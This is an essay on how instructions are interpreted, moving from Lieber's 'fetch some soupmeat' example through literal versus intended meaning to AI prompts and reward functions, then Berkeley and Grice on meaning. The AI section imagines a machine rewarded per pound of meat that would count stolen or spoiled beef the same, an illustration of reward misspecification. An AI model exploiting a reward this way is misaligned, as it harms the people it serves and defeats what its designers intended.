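# What an instruction means: stated aims, underlying intentions and the objectives given to AI systems

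## The gap between an instruction and what is wanted

An instruction is a request or order from one party, whom economists and lawyers call the principal, to another, the agent, who carries it out. The pair may be a client and her lawyer, a legislature and its officials, or a person and a computer program. Hardly any instruction states everything the principal wants. The agent has to work out the rest, and can get it wrong by following the words too closely or by straying too far from them.

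A small domestic example has served lawyers for this problem since the 1830s. It comes from Francis Lieber, in *Legal and Political Hermeneutics*, a treatise on interpretation that first appeared as a book in 1839. A housekeeper hands a servant some money and says "fetch some soupmeat". Orders do not get much simpler, and Lieber still counted eight things that the servant has to work out for himself:

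1. He should go now, or when his other work allows. If the order comes in the evening, he should go the next day at the usual hour.
2. The money is to pay for the meat and is not a present.
3. The meat should be the kind, and from the part of the animal, that this household normally puts in its soup.
4. He should get the best he can at a fair price.
5. He should go to the family's usual butcher, or to some convenient stall, and not to the far side of town.
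6. The change comes back.
7. The meat arrives with nothing nasty or harmful added to it.
8. The meat is for the family and not for him.

Lieber says the housekeeper could have spelled all this out, but it would not have helped, because each of the eight points would need points of its own, such as what a fair price is or which stalls count as convenient. He recalls nursery stories about a pedant so anxious to speak with absolute clearness that he never manages to ask for food, and starves. William Hammond, the Iowa law professor who edited the 1880 edition, added a real case. In 1838 a boiler exploded on a Thames steamer and killed a fireman. The coroner's jury described the accident in a very long sentence, so detailed that it included the ten gallons of scalding water and the half bushel of cinders. The Court of Queen's Bench still found the sentence fatally defective, because the jury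 had given no time for the explosion, and "instantly died" might mean the instant after, which might fall on the next day.

In *Fetch Some Soupmeat*, Eskridge (1995) gives two reasons why a servant sent for soup meat usually brings it back. The housekeeper and the servant start from the same assumptions, and those assumptions hold up during the errand. Either condition can fail. The first fails when a new servant doesn't know which butcher the family uses, and the second when an experienced servant finds the usual butcher's shop shut.

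Lieber's own answer was that the servant needs "common sense and good faith", which are two separate requirements. The servant has to know the house to choose the right cut, and has to be honest to return the change, since someone can know whose change it is and still keep it.

### From the words to the wish

The story contains five different things. They normally line up, which is why nobody bothers to tell them apart.

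The words are "fetch some soupmeat". Their literal content is the request they express under the conventions of the language, once the hearer has worked out what words such as "it" and "here" refer to. The speaker's meaning is what the housekeeper intends the servant to recognise as her request (the philosopher Paul Grice built his analysis of meaning on intentions of this kind). Her purpose is the further result she wants, presumably soup. Last is what she would want if she were better informed. A small change to the story can make any of these differ from the next.

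The same words can have different literal content. If the housekeeper points down the street and says "fetch some more of that from there", she is requesting one thing when she points at the butcher's on Monday and another when she points at the baker's on Tuesday. Ambiguity has the same effect. Lieber mentions an English tavern keeper, whose inn had the sign of a crown, who joked that he had made his son heir to the crown. The judges who sentenced him for treason maintained that they were reading him literally, but they had picked the wrong one of two things that "crown" can conventionally stand for.

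Literal content and speaker's meaning can differ even more easily. A servant told to fetch some soup meat could return after a fortnight with one ounce of gristle from a butcher two towns away, and he would have followed the instruction literally without doing what the speaker meant. A speaker can also make a request without literally stating it. If the housekeeper holds out a few coins and says, "We have no meat for the soup," the sentence literally describes only what is missing from the larder, but the housekeeper is asking the servant to buy meat. If he replies "what a pity" and goes on sweeping, he has understood every word but missed the request.

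Now suppose the butcher has sold out of beef but has a good fowl. The servant knows the housekeeper meant the usual meat, but whether he should buy the fowl depends on why she wanted the beef. She may even be hiding her purpose from him. Perhaps she wants him out of the kitchen for an hour while she wraps his birthday present. In that case, she gets what she wanted even if the butcher's shop is shut and he comes home without the meat she asked for.

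The last pair is harder to separate. Suppose the housekeeper wants to serve the evening's guests a rich beef soup, but the servant hears at the market that they are fasting and will eat no meat. The housekeeper has not heard this, so her purpose has not changed, though she would drop the plan if she knew. Buying beef would serve her current purpose but not the one she would have if she knew about the fast.

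The fifth item, what the housekeeper would want if she knew more, is separate from the fourth because people who learn more sometimes come to want something that served none of their earlier purposes. In her case the two are hard to tell apart, since she arguably wanted to please her guests all along. Her purposes form a chain: the meat is for the soup, the soup for the dinner, the dinner for the guests, and the guests for the family's standing in the town. Whether the fast shows that she chose a poor means or had the wrong aim depends on which of these purposes we count as her aim. The fifth item also rests on weaker evidence. She did say certain words, mean something by them and have a purpose in view, but what she would want if she knew more is a conjecture, and she might get it wrong herself.

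### Reading too literally and reading too freely

An agent reads an instruction too literally when it follows the literal meaning although the speaker meant something else, and too freely when it replaces what she meant with a purpose or wish it attributed to her without good enough grounds.

Medieval bishops are an example of the first. Canon law forbade the clergy to shed human blood, so many bishops who wanted to fight carried maces without points, Lieber reports. Philippe de Dreux, bishop of Beauvais, used his to kill everyone he could reach at the battle of Bouvines. Some of these men may have sincerely believed in the distinction between cutting a man and crushing him, or they may just have found it convenient. Either way it was a bad reading, since the rule was hardly meant to regulate the choice of weapon. Lieber disliked calling such readings "literal" because he thought these readers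 wrenched words out of their sense while pretending to stick to them. The example of the tavern keeper's judges supports his view, but the everyday term is clear enough to keep.

The complaint is much older than Lieber. In *Pro Caecina*, a speech probably from 69 BC, Cicero argued for a man whom armed men had kept off an estate. The other side admitted this, but argued that somebody who never reached the land could not have been "driven out" of it, only driven away. Cicero replied that this kind of reading could invalidate any statute, treaty or will, and that masters would lose all authority at home if they let their slaves obey only the letter of an order. As the man's advocate, he had a reason to argue this way, and he observed in the same speech that people usually plead fairness when the wording favours their opponents.

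The United States post office provides an example of reading an instruction too freely. In August 1835 the postmaster of New York held back publications that abolitionists were sending to the South, and he asked the postmaster-general for instructions. The postmaster-general replied that nothing in the postal law authorised refusing papers because of their contents. He nevertheless left the postmaster to act on his own responsibility, reasoning that the post existed for the people's convenience and communication, not their destruction, and so should not aid destructive measures.

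The postmaster-general's purpose was so general that it is difficult to quarrel with, and his argument would therefore cover any letter an official thought harmful. Some two decades later, under President Buchanan, another postmaster-general decided that every postmaster should stop and destroy "inflammatory" writings, which meant writings against slavery. "Where is it to stop?" Lieber asked. He thought officials could not always avoid this kind of reasoning, but he wanted them, where feasible, to ask the legislature afterwards for an act of indemnity, so that somebody else would judge whether the emergency had been real. He also thought readers go astray because, when they have to guess at a motive, they tend to assume the one they would have had themselves.

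Neither error is safe to lean towards, and American judges still disagree about which is worse. Brannon (2023) explains in *Statutory Interpretation*, a report for the US Congress, that "purposivists" prefer the reading that advances a statute's purpose, while "textualists" confine themselves mainly to its text, and that each camp claims to be the one deferring to the legislature.

### Prompts and rewards

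People tell AI systems what to do in two main ways. One is the prompt, which is the text a person gives a language model to respond to. A language model is a program that has learned from an enormous quantity of text to produce more text. "Summarise this contract for my mother" is an instruction in the same sense as the housekeeper's, and it has the same sort of gaps. It leaves out how long the summary should be, what the mother already knows, and if she is deciding whether to sign.

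A model can also have more than one principal. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how the company wants its Claude models to behave, names three: Anthropic itself, the "operators" who build products on the models, and the end users. The company asks the model to attend to people's deeper interests and intentions, and distinguishes helpfulness from "naive instruction-following". It says that judgment can handle situations no rule foresaw but is harder to predict and check than rule-following, much as textualists argue about legal interpretation. As the company acknowledges, the document is evidence of what Anthropic wants, not of what its models do.

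The other way to give a system an aim is with a number. An objective here is whatever a designer sets a system to achieve, often a quantity to make as large as possible. In reinforcement learning, a common training method, the system produces an output, a reward function assigns it a number, and the training procedure adjusts the system to make high-reward outputs more likely. The reward for responding to the input *x* with the output *y* is usually written *r*(*x*, *y*). Test scores have a similar but slower effect, because developers keep the version that scores best.

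Suppose a machine is trained for the servant's job with a reward of one point for every pound of meat on the kitchen table by noon. It gets the same reward for spoiled meat as for fresh, and for beef taken from the neighbour's larder as for beef bought from the butcher. The reward leaves out all eight of Lieber's points, including those about honesty. The designer can subtract points for money spent, then for distance walked, then for complaints from the neighbours, but is soon in the position of the pedant in the nursery story. The designer is also worse off than the housekeeper in one respect, because a servant brings common sense to a bad list, whereas the training procedure adjusts the machine by the reward alone, and anything the designer had in mind but left out of the reward has no effect.

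The alignment problem is the problem of getting AI systems to do what people actually want. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) traces it to this difference between the specified reward and what the designer, the user and anyone else affected by the system's behaviour value. The paper also points out that economists have long studied a similar problem, the principal-agent problem, which asks how a principal can get an agent to pursue the principal's objective. In theory, the solution is a "complete contingent contract", which *Learning from Learning Machines* (2020) describes as specifying the agent's reward for every possible action in every possible state of the world.

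Nobody writes complete contracts. *Societal Alignment Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment* (2025) applies this point to language models, where a complete contract would have to specify the right value of *r*(*x*, *y*) for every pair of input and output. Designers cannot list all the situations in advance, and even if they could, they would still have to turn complicated human values into numbers.

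Ordinary contracts work because law and custom supply the terms that the parties left out, much as a servant knows from the household's habits which butcher to use. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield therefore want research on AI that can fill gaps as people do, by drawing on laws, customs and habits like these. This seems right as far as it goes, but the comparison with economics is inexact in one respect. Economists usually worry about an agent who understands the contract well enough but has interests of his own, whereas the designer of the meat-fetching machine has a problem even if the machine has no competing interests.

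Language models commonly receive both forms of instruction, since developers train them with rewards and people later prompt them. A badly chosen reward can therefore produce a model that misinterprets requests, or one that interprets them correctly but does something else.

How much of this mismatch anyone can repair depends on four questions that the soup meat story leaves open. The first is what determines the housekeeper's meaning, especially on a point she never considered. The second is why the mismatch should get worse the harder an agent works at the stated aim, as it does under Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to stop tracking what it measured once people use it as a target. The third is whether an agent can infer the intention from the words, the circumstances and the principal's conduct, or sometimes has to ask. The fourth is which errand the servant should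 run if what the housekeeper meant, what she was after and what she would want on learning about the fast call for three different ones.

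## Berkeley on understanding words through the speaker's purpose

George Berkeley pointed out in *A Treatise Concerning the Principles of Human Knowledge* (1710) that people often speak to affect a hearer in some way other than giving him an idea, and that their words can work perfectly well when they do. He was arguing against what he called the "received opinion", a general form of the view that the idea in the housekeeper's head fixes her meaning. On that view, she thinks of a piece of beef, the word "soupmeat" stands for that idea, and the servant has understood her once he has the same idea.

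### The received opinion

The received opinion is that language exists only to communicate ideas and that every meaningful name stands for an idea. Philosophers of the period used "idea" to mean roughly whatever the mind has before it when it perceives, remembers or imagines something.

Berkeley found the view in John Locke's *Essay Concerning Human Understanding*. Locke began from the fact that ideas are private. Nobody can look into the housekeeper's mind, so she needs a public sign for what she is thinking. Fields (2021), in *Berkeley on the Meaning of General Terms*, finds two conditions in Locke for a word to do this job. It must stand for exactly one idea in the speaker's mind and exactly one in the hearer's, and the two ideas must be alike. General words can fail the second condition. If Maya says "animal" while thinking of a scorpion, and Grace hears her and thinks of a hawk, their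 ideas don't match, so Grace has not understood. To avoid this, Locke supposed that both have an abstract idea of an animal, which leaves out whatever distinguishes scorpions from hawks.

Berkeley thought nobody could have an abstract general idea. Locke had admitted that the general idea of a triangle took some skill to form, since the triangle could not be equilateral, scalene or any other particular kind, but had to be "all and none of these at once". Berkeley asked his readers to check whether they could find such an idea in their own minds.

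The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Berkeley on meaning* leaves open whether Locke held the simple theory that Berkeley took from him. The question is harder to settle because the two men may not have meant quite the same thing by "idea". Berkeley certainly held the theory when he was young. "All significant words stand for Ideas," he wrote in his private notebooks, and in another entry he called it absurd to use a word without an idea. He told the Dublin Philosophical Society the same thing in 1707. Later notebook entries make exceptions for the words of arithmetic and for words that refer to acts of will. Fields dates Berkeley's break with the theory to 1707 or 1708 and traces it to a verse in the Bible.

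### The argument of 1710

Section 19 of the Introduction to the *Principles* explains how the received opinion led people to believe in abstract ideas. Their reasoning went like this:

1. Every significant name stands for an idea.
2. Some names are significant although they do not always mark out a particular idea that anyone can conceive.
3. So these names must stand for abstract ideas.

Berkeley accepts the second step and thinks the conclusion impossible, so he has to weaken or drop the first. In section 18 he says that a general name such as "triangle" can stand equally well for any particular triangle, and that a definition can keep its use consistent without tying it to a single idea. Section 19 compares language to algebra. Each letter in an equation marks a quantity, but someone working through the equation doesn't have to think of that quantity at every line, and Berkeley thinks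 we mostly read and talk in the same way. So far this barely weakens the received opinion, because the letters still stand for quantities and anyone who wants the numbers can put them back.

Section 20 does more damage, since it attacks the claim about what language is for. It comes to this:

1. People use words to communicate ideas, and also to raise a passion, to prompt or prevent an action, or to put someone's mind in a certain disposition.
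2. When they have one of these other aims, communicating an idea is often just a means to it.
3. Familiarity can make the means unnecessary. Words that once frightened people by giving them an idea of something frightening come to frighten them directly.
4. These are proper uses of language.
5. So a speaker can use a general name properly without intending it to raise one of his own ideas in the hearer.

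Berkeley doesn't spell out the step from there to a conclusion about meaning, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy does. If the purpose of language is to pass on ideas, a word has meaning when it suggests the right idea. If language has other purposes as well, a word might have meaning because it serves one of those.

Berkeley supports his view with a few examples. He says we can be moved by the promise of a good thing without having an idea of what it is, and frightened by a threat of danger without thinking of any particular harm. The draft of the Introduction, which Fields quotes, shows that the first example came from St Paul, who wrote that no eye has seen, no ear has heard and no heart has conceived what God has prepared for those who love him. Anyone who takes this verse literally must admit to having no clear idea of what it promises, yet Berkeley thought no reader would dare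 call it empty.

In the draft, Berkeley also explains how the promise could work. When people hear the word "reward" in everyday life, they usually have an idea of the particular thing on offer, such as their wages. They also feel willing to do what will earn it and want to please whoever is offering. After this has happened often enough, the promise alone can make them willing. An inspired writer can therefore use the words "good thing" to encourage his readers without giving them any idea of what they will get. Berkeley concludes that people often use general names quite properly "without the speaker designing them for marks of ideas of his own". He kept this remark almost word for word in the published text.

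Berkeley's other example is a proper name, which should be the easiest case for the received opinion. A schoolman, a philosopher in the medieval tradition, tells him "Aristotle hath said it". Berkeley thinks the man means only to make him accept the opinion with the deference that custom has attached to Aristotle's name. He adds that this effect is so quick in people who habitually defer to Aristotle that no idea of Aristotle's person, writings or reputation could have come first.

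When Berkeley says what the schoolman "means", he describes the effect the schoolman is trying to have on him. He doesn't distinguish the speaker's meaning from the speaker's purpose, though the two differed in the housekeeper's case.

The argument is good, but its third premise is shaky because it rests on introspection. A defender of the received opinion can say that the idea of Aristotle does occur, but too briefly to notice. Berkeley's remark about speed doesn't settle this, because it assumes that ideas are slow. The promise of a good thing is harder to explain away, since even careful reflection doesn't produce the missing idea. But a reader who knows who is offering the thing, on what conditions, and that it is good has most of what she needs to understand any promise. The example is strong evidence that a phrase can serve its purpose without its own idea, but weak evidence that a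 whole sentence can.

Berkeley still aimed to communicate ideas, and denied only that this was the "chief and only end" of language. At the end of the same Introduction, he asks readers to try to have "the same train of thoughts" in reading his words that he had in writing them, which is what the received opinion requires.

### Rules to act by

Berkeley returned to the subject in *Alciphron* (1732), a set of dialogues defending Christianity against free-thinkers. In the seventh dialogue Alciphron, one of the free-thinkers, attacks the doctrine of grace, the gift by which God is supposed to turn people from bad habits to good ones. He says that the word "grace" gives him no idea, and that nobody can believe a doctrine whose words give them no ideas. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, John Toland had used a similar argument to claim that Christianity should rid itself of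 mysteries such as the Trinity.

Euphranor, who speaks for Berkeley, doesn't claim to have an idea of grace. He replies that words can also influence conduct, either by stirring emotions, as Berkeley had said in 1710, or by "forming rules for us to act by", which is new. One of his examples is a card game in which the players move their counters by the rules and don't have to think of the money the counters stand for until they settle up.

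His main example is "force". Alciphron is sure he has a clear idea of it, and defines it as whatever in bodies produces motion and other effects we can perceive. Euphranor asks him to leave out the bodies and the effects and consider force by itself, and Alciphron can't. Yet mechanics is full of true and useful statements about force, and people who know them can build engines and predict the motions of the stars. If "force" is meaningful even though Alciphron has no idea of force by itself, he can't object to "grace" merely because he has no idea of it.

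Euphranor then extends the point to belief. He says that a person can have a "practical faith", which shows in what she wills and does, whether or not she has precise ideas to go with it. She assents to a doctrine of this kind by letting it guide her. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that calling such a doctrine true must then mean something like that it guides people rightly.

The comparison with mechanics is a little too favorable to grace. The rules of mechanics are definite, and if they were wrong the engines wouldn't run. It is much less clear what would count as a failure of the doctrine of grace, which inspires good conduct through the emotions.

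In a chapter of *Berkeley's Doctrine of Signs* (Fasko and West 2024), Margaret Atherton thinks that scholars have misread the whole exchange. In her view Berkeley had no theory of meaning, and Euphranor is talking about knowledge. On her reading, he shows that we have no *distinct* idea of force apart from bodies and their motions, but can still know force as a relation between bodies. Grace would likewise be a relation between God and believers. Atherton adds that no believer in Berkeley's day would have accepted grace as a useful fiction. She is right that Alciphron opens with an attack on faith, and that much of what follows is about assent. But Euphranor also says that a discourse can be "useful and significant" even if its words don't each bring a distinct idea to mind, so the question of what makes it significant remains.

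### Three readings of Berkeley

Pearce (2021), in *Berkeley's Theory of Language*, compares three answers: a modified ideational theory, a speaker intentions theory and a use theory.

The modified ideational theory holds that words get their meaning from ideas, but in a looser way than Locke thought. *Berkeley's Theory of Meaning* gives one version, in which Berkeley agrees with Locke that words carry ideas from speaker to hearer but thinks that ideas themselves need interpreting and can change meaning with context. Fields also keeps ideas central, taking "animal" to mean all the particular animals, or ideas of them, that the word can equally well stand for. A speaker and hearer can therefore understand each other without having matching ideas.

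This fits what Berkeley says about triangles very well, but the promise of a good thing is a problem for it. To solve this problem, Fields imagines an employer who promises a worker a reward without saying how much. Only the employer has an idea of the payment, but the promise still makes the worker willing to work. Since his willingness is an effect of the employer's idea, it can be a sign of that idea, as a blush is a sign of embarrassment. In St Paul's verse, the ideas are God's, and the reader's zeal is the sign of them.

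An effect is informative only to someone who has learned what causes it. Berkeley says that one idea comes to suggest another after people have observed the connection between them. The worker may have learned the connection from other employers and other paydays. Fields rightly replies that cause and effect can be connected without one mind perceiving both, but this doesn't explain how a reader who has never had access to God's ideas learns to take her own zeal as a sign of them.

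The speaker intentions theory ties the meaning of words to what the speaker intends to do with them. It is hard to say who interprets Berkeley this way. Roberts, in *Berkeley*, sorts the main interpretations into ideational, use and mixed theories, with no separate category for speaker intentions. A mixed theory is ideational for some kinds of talk and use-based for others.

Kenneth Winkler is the nearest thing to a defender. In a 2009 paper, whose abstract appears in PhilArchive's Berkeley bibliography, he argues that Locke was an "intentionalist", someone who thinks we interpret speech and writing largely to recover what the speaker or writer intended. He says Berkeley and Hume shared this commitment and that recent interpreters have mostly left it unexplored.

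Locke's guide to reading St Paul's letters is good evidence for this in his case. He told readers to take Paul's terms in Paul's own sense, whatever later philosophers had done with them, and said that we don't understand an author until we have painted "his very ideas and thoughts in our minds". In Hume's *Dialogues Concerning Natural Religion*, a character called Demea says that when he reads a book he enters into the author's mind and intention, and for a moment becomes him. Demea doesn't usually speak for Hume, but Hume treats this remark as a commonplace that none of the other characters would dispute. Berkeley's request that readers recover his train of thoughts reflects the same view, as does his explanation of what the schoolman meant.

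Intentionalism in this sense, however, is a claim about what readers are trying to find out. Someone who held the received opinion could accept all of it and add that speakers intend to convey their ideas. Berkeley goes further when he says that the schoolman intends something else. But in his remark about the speaker's design, he says only what speakers often do *not* intend. He never says that intentions give words their meaning, so if he had a theory of meaning based on speakers' intentions, he didn't spell it out.

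On the use theory, a word has meaning because of the part it plays in an activity with rules. Pearce argues that this theory, unlike the other two, makes sense of what Berkeley says about language in both his early and late work. According to a discussion of Pearce's 2017 book on Berkeley in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, "force" and "Trinity" are meaningful because of what we do with them in our scientific and religious theories, which serve practical ends. We use the scientific theories to calculate motions, and the religious ones influence our moral conduct.

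The use theory is strongest on the word "force". An engineer working alone to calculate the forces on a bridge isn't trying to affect a hearer, so a theory based on the effects speakers intend to have on hearers explains little about her use of the word. The ideational theory is also hard to apply, because she has no separate idea of force. But she does have rules for using the word, and the bridge depends on her getting them right.

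Religion is harder for the use theory to explain, as Fields argues in an exchange listed in the PhilArchive bibliography. On the use theory, a true religious belief consists in being disposed to follow certain rules. But Berkeley thought Christian revelation was universally true. If a doctrine is true because it guides its followers well, it is hard to see how it could be true for people who have never heard of it. Fields prefers to say that the doctrine's meaning lies in ideas in God's mind, and that believers assent to it at second hand, leaving the content to God.

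Pearce replied in 2022 that the doctrines are indeed universally true, but that God's commands make them true, rather than any human or divine ideas. These commands are universal and direct the life of the Christian community towards the good.

This seems a fair answer, but it brings the use theory closer to the speaker intentions theory. A command comes from someone, and this one has a purpose. On Pearce's account, finding out whether believers are using "grace" rightly would mean asking what God has told them to do, and presumably why. So Pearce appeals to the speaker to decide which use of a religious word is right, much as Fields does, though the engineer with her notebook doesn't need to.

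### Moved without seeing, and seeing without being moved

To test how far the speaker's purpose explains understanding, suppose two students are arguing with the schoolman, and he tells them "Aristotle hath said it". He wants them to stop objecting and defer.

The first student has heard the phrase so often that he falls silent whenever he hears it, without realizing that anyone is asking him for anything. The second student understands what the schoolman wants, but she thinks Aristotle was wrong and keeps objecting.

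Only the second student understood the schoolman and could tell us what he meant. The schoolman got what he wanted from the first student too, but he could have got it by banging on the table. That student was responding to the sound of the phrase, so he would have gone quiet even if the schoolman had been making fun of a colleague who talked like that.

This is consistent with Berkeley's claim that language has ends other than communicating ideas, but it means that a speaker's success or failure in achieving one of those ends doesn't prove whether the hearer has understood. Euphranor's practical faith may be a good account of assent, but understanding must be something else, since people understand many orders that they refuse to carry out.

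The case is awkward for any reading that equates the meaning of words with the feeling or action they produce, since the first student would then be the better listener. It is awkward for Fields too. A worker who is unmoved by the promise of a reward has no willingness that could serve as a sign of the employer's idea, yet he has understood the offer as well as a worker who starts the job. Fields could say that the promise must have had some other effect on him, but then willingness is not essential to understanding the offer.

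The use theory can account for the second student if understanding a word means knowing the rules for its use, because an unbeliever can learn what the doctrine of grace requires of believers without being disposed to do any of it. The speaker intentions theory can also account for her if understanding requires recognising the speaker's intention, as in Paul Grice's later analysis, but not fulfilling it.

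But she doesn't need to recognise all of the schoolman's aims to understand him. He may have used Aristotle's name because he had run out of arguments, and he will hope nobody notices. If she does notice, she learns something about him that isn't part of what he meant. Similarly, the servant sent out for meat while the housekeeper wrapped his present understood her request without knowing its purpose.

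A servant can therefore understand an order without knowing its purpose. But reflexes like the first student's aren't enough, even if they usually lead him to buy the right meat. If he were trained to set off for the butcher's at the word "soupmeat", he would go even when the housekeeper told him that they already had plenty of it.

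## What a speaker means and what the sentence says

Grice (1957), in *Meaning*, explained that a servant who hears "soupmeat" should go to the butcher's because he recognises that the housekeeper wants him to. He isn't obeying anybody if the mere sound of the word sends him there.

Grice was arguing against C. L. Stevenson, who held, roughly, that a sign has meaning if hearers have been conditioned to react to it with a certain attitude and speakers tend to produce it when they have that attitude. Grice replied that people tend to put on a tail coat when they are about to go to a dance, and anyone who sees them do it will probably conclude that they are going to one, yet nobody says anything by putting on a tail coat. Stevenson's theory also covered only what a sign usually means, so it couldn't account for a speaker who means something unusual by it.

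Grice distinguished natural meaning from non-natural meaning, which he wanted to analyse. If spots mean measles in the natural sense, the patient has measles. Three rings on a bus bell have non-natural meaning, so they can mean that the bus is full even when the conductor is mistaken. An empty larder naturally means that the household has no meat, while the housekeeper's remark "we have no meat" means the same thing non-naturally.

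### Three intentions

For an instruction, his analysis comes to this. A speaker means that the hearer should do something if

1. she intends him to do it,
2. she intends him to recognise that she intends this, and
3. she intends his recognition to be part of his reason for doing it.

The first clause excludes words that nobody is using to get anything done. If the housekeeper reads the line "fetch some soupmeat" aloud from a novel, she isn't asking anyone to fetch it.

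The second excludes hints that work just as well when the intention behind them goes unnoticed. Navarro (2017), in *Intention (Including Speech Acts)*, imagines someone who wants his partner to buy milk and leaves the empty bottle on the kitchen table. He doesn't mind whether she realises that he did it on purpose. If she sees the bottle and buys milk, he has got what he wanted, but he hasn't asked her for anything. In Grice's own example, a man leaves someone else's handkerchief near the scene of a murder, and his plan fails if the detective recognises what he is trying to do.

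The third clause is the least obvious. Grice imagines getting a very greedy man to leave his room by throwing a pound note out of the window. The man may see what Grice wants, but he leaves to get the money, and he would have left if the wind had blown the note out. If Grice points to the door instead, the man has to recognise what Grice wants before the gesture gives him any reason to go. A policeman can stop a car by standing in its way or by waving, but he tells the driver to stop only when he waves.

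Grice added that the hearer's recognition of the speaker's intention must be a reason for the hearer's response and not merely its cause. Suppose a man can't help blushing whenever he recognises a special grunt as someone's attempt to make him blush. Grice denied that the grunt would mean anything, because the man can't control whether he blushes, whereas a servant can decide whether to go to the butcher's.

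The third clause may be too strict. Grice thought the speaker must not regard the effect as a foregone conclusion. But suppose the servant buys soup meat every Monday, and one Monday the housekeeper tells him to, although she is sure he would have bought it anyway. She surely still means what she says.

The analysis also separates what a speaker means from her purpose in speaking. The housekeeper wants the servant to buy meat so that the family can have soup, but Grice leaves the soup out of what she meant because it depends on the meat arriving, not on anything the servant recognises. Similarly, if she tells him something only because the news will make him act, his action isn't part of her meaning. "We have no meat for the soup" is still a request if she intends him to go because he sees that she wants him to. If she only hopes that the thought of a poor supper will make him go, she has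 only informed him that there is no meat.

This seems like a lot for a speaker to intend. Grice said he did not want to fill our talk with "armies of complicated psychological occurrences", and he thought speakers rarely made explicit plans of this kind. Unless we have good reason to think otherwise, we presume that a speaker intends what people normally convey by her words. When the words could mean more than one thing, we look at what she is doing, so we assume that a man who shouts for a pump at a fire doesn't want a bicycle pump. These are sensible rules for attributing intentions, but they don't show that speakers have those intentions. *Three Mistakes About Semantic Intentions* (2020) raises a similar doubt about theories on which a speaker refers to a thing by intending to refer to it. It argues that it is implausible that referring consists in having intentions about one's own words.

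### Requests that go beyond the words

In lectures of 1967, Grice explained how a hearer gets from what a speaker literally says to the rest of what she means. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pragmatics* (2006), his starting point was the "cooperative principle", which tells speakers to contribute what the accepted purpose of the conversation requires at that stage. Four groups of maxims spell it out:

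- **Quantity:** give as much information as the exchange requires, and no more.
- **Quality:** don't say what you believe to be false or lack the evidence for.
- **Relation:** be relevant.
- **Manner:** be clear, brief and orderly, and avoid ambiguity.

Grice wrote these maxims mainly with statements in mind. A request isn't true or false, so the maxims of quality apply to it only by analogy (don't ask for what you don't want). The others apply easily to requests. "Scrub the pot and put the soup on" suggests an order of work, though "and" doesn't literally require one. "Bring me some of the eggs" suggests that the housekeeper doesn't want all of them, since otherwise she would have asked for them all.

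Grice called what a speaker communicates in this way, without literally saying it, an implicature. He thought that the hearer must be able to work it out by argument, even if in practice he just sees it. When the housekeeper holds out some coins and says "We have no meat for the soup", the servant could reason as follows:

1. She has said only that there is no meat for the soup.
2. I have no reason to think she has stopped cooperating, so the remark should be relevant to me and to the coins.
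3. It would be relevant if she wanted me to buy some.
4. She knows that I can work this out, and she has done nothing to stop me.
5. So she is asking me to buy meat.

Grice described two ways to cancel an implicature. A speaker can cancel one explicitly by adding words that take it back. The housekeeper can say, "We have no meat for the soup, but don't go out, we'll have it with beans," without contradicting herself. She can't say "Fetch some soupmeat, but don't fetch any" without contradiction, because the second clause takes back the literal content of the first. The context can also cancel an implicature. If she says "We have no meat for the soup" to a guest who is peering into his bowl, she is apologising, not asking him to fetch some.

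The test is more reliable for identifying literal content than for identifying implicatures. If a speaker can't take something back without contradiction, it belongs to the literal content, but she can also take back things that aren't implicatures. At the fire, the man could cancel one reading of "pump" by adding "the bicycle pump, I mean". That reading belongs to what he literally said, because Grice counted the choice between the senses of an ambiguous word as part of what the speaker says.

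### The captured soldier

John Searle thought that Grice had neglected what the words themselves mean. In *What is a speech act?*, Searle (1965) imagines an American soldier captured by Italian troops in the Second World War. The soldier wants them to believe he is a German officer and let him go. The only German he knows is a line from a poem he learned at school, which asks whether the listener knows the land where the lemon trees bloom. He recites it, trusting that the Italians know too little German to understand it.

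The soldier intends his listeners to believe that he is a German officer, and to believe it because they recognise that he is trying to tell them so. Grice's conditions seem to hold, but Searle finds it plainly false that the soldier means "I am a German officer" by a line about lemon trees.

Searle's remedy is to require that speakers who use words literally also intend the hearer to recognise their intention through the rules that connect those words with the intended effect. The housekeeper does intend this, because she expects the servant to work out what she wants from the English meanings of "fetch" and "soupmeat". The soldier knows that no rule of German connects his line with being an officer, and he is counting on the Italians not to know that.

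*Searle's objection*, part of an Open University course on language and thought, gives two replies Grice could make. He could insist that the soldier does mean he is a German officer, whatever our intuitions. Or he could accept a weaker condition, that the speaker's intention has to fit what *she thinks* the words mean. This condition excludes the soldier and depends only on his own mind. If his instructors had wrongly told him that the line means "I am a German officer", he would satisfy the weaker condition but not Searle's, and people disagree about whether he would then mean that he is a German officer.

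Some of this disagreement goes away if we separate literal content from the speaker's meaning. If a foreign housekeeper asks for "soupmeat", believing it is the English word for soap, she literally asks for meat but means soap. Searle's condition specifies when the two agree, which matters a great deal to a servant who has only the housekeeper's words to go on. It can't be a condition on all meaning, since Grice could have got rid of his visitor by pointing, without words.

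### Humpty Dumpty's glory

A speaker's intention counts for much, but McDonald's *The return of Humpty Dumpty* reports broad agreement among philosophers of language that speakers cannot make words mean whatever they choose. Humpty Dumpty claims to do this in Lewis Carroll's *Through the Looking-Glass*. He says "There's glory for you" and explains to a baffled Alice that by "glory" he meant a nice knock-down argument. People can change what words mean, but it takes a group effort and something like consensus. Judges have also used Humpty Dumpty as a warning, and McDonald mentions *Liversidge v. Anderson*, a British case of 1942.

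The Open University course adds that meaning is of little use if the audience can't work it out. Alice is confused because Humpty Dumpty didn't tell her beforehand how he would use the word.

Grice's analysis provides a reply to Humpty Dumpty. A speaker who intends to affect a hearer partly through the hearer's recognition of that intention must think there is some chance the hearer will recognise it. Humpty Dumpty admits that Alice couldn't have known what he meant by "glory" until he told her, so he may have wished her to understand him, but he can hardly have intended it. If he had told her first, he could have meant "a knock-down argument" by it. Similarly, a housekeeper and her servant might agree that "see to the soup" will mean "get rid of these visitors" in their house, and it would then have that meaning there.

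So a speaker can mean almost anything by any words, provided she has reason to expect the hearer to understand what she means. This condition doesn't rule out the example of the captured soldier, who had good reason to expect that his message would be understood.

### Which comes first

Both replies to Searle leave Grice needing to explain how sentences get their meaning. As Navarro observes, someone who writes "We've run out of milk!" on a note chooses those words because they already have a meaning. If Grice wants to explain the meaning of language by speakers' intentions, he can't take that meaning for granted. He answered that sentences acquire a standing meaning when people regularly use them with the same communicative intention.

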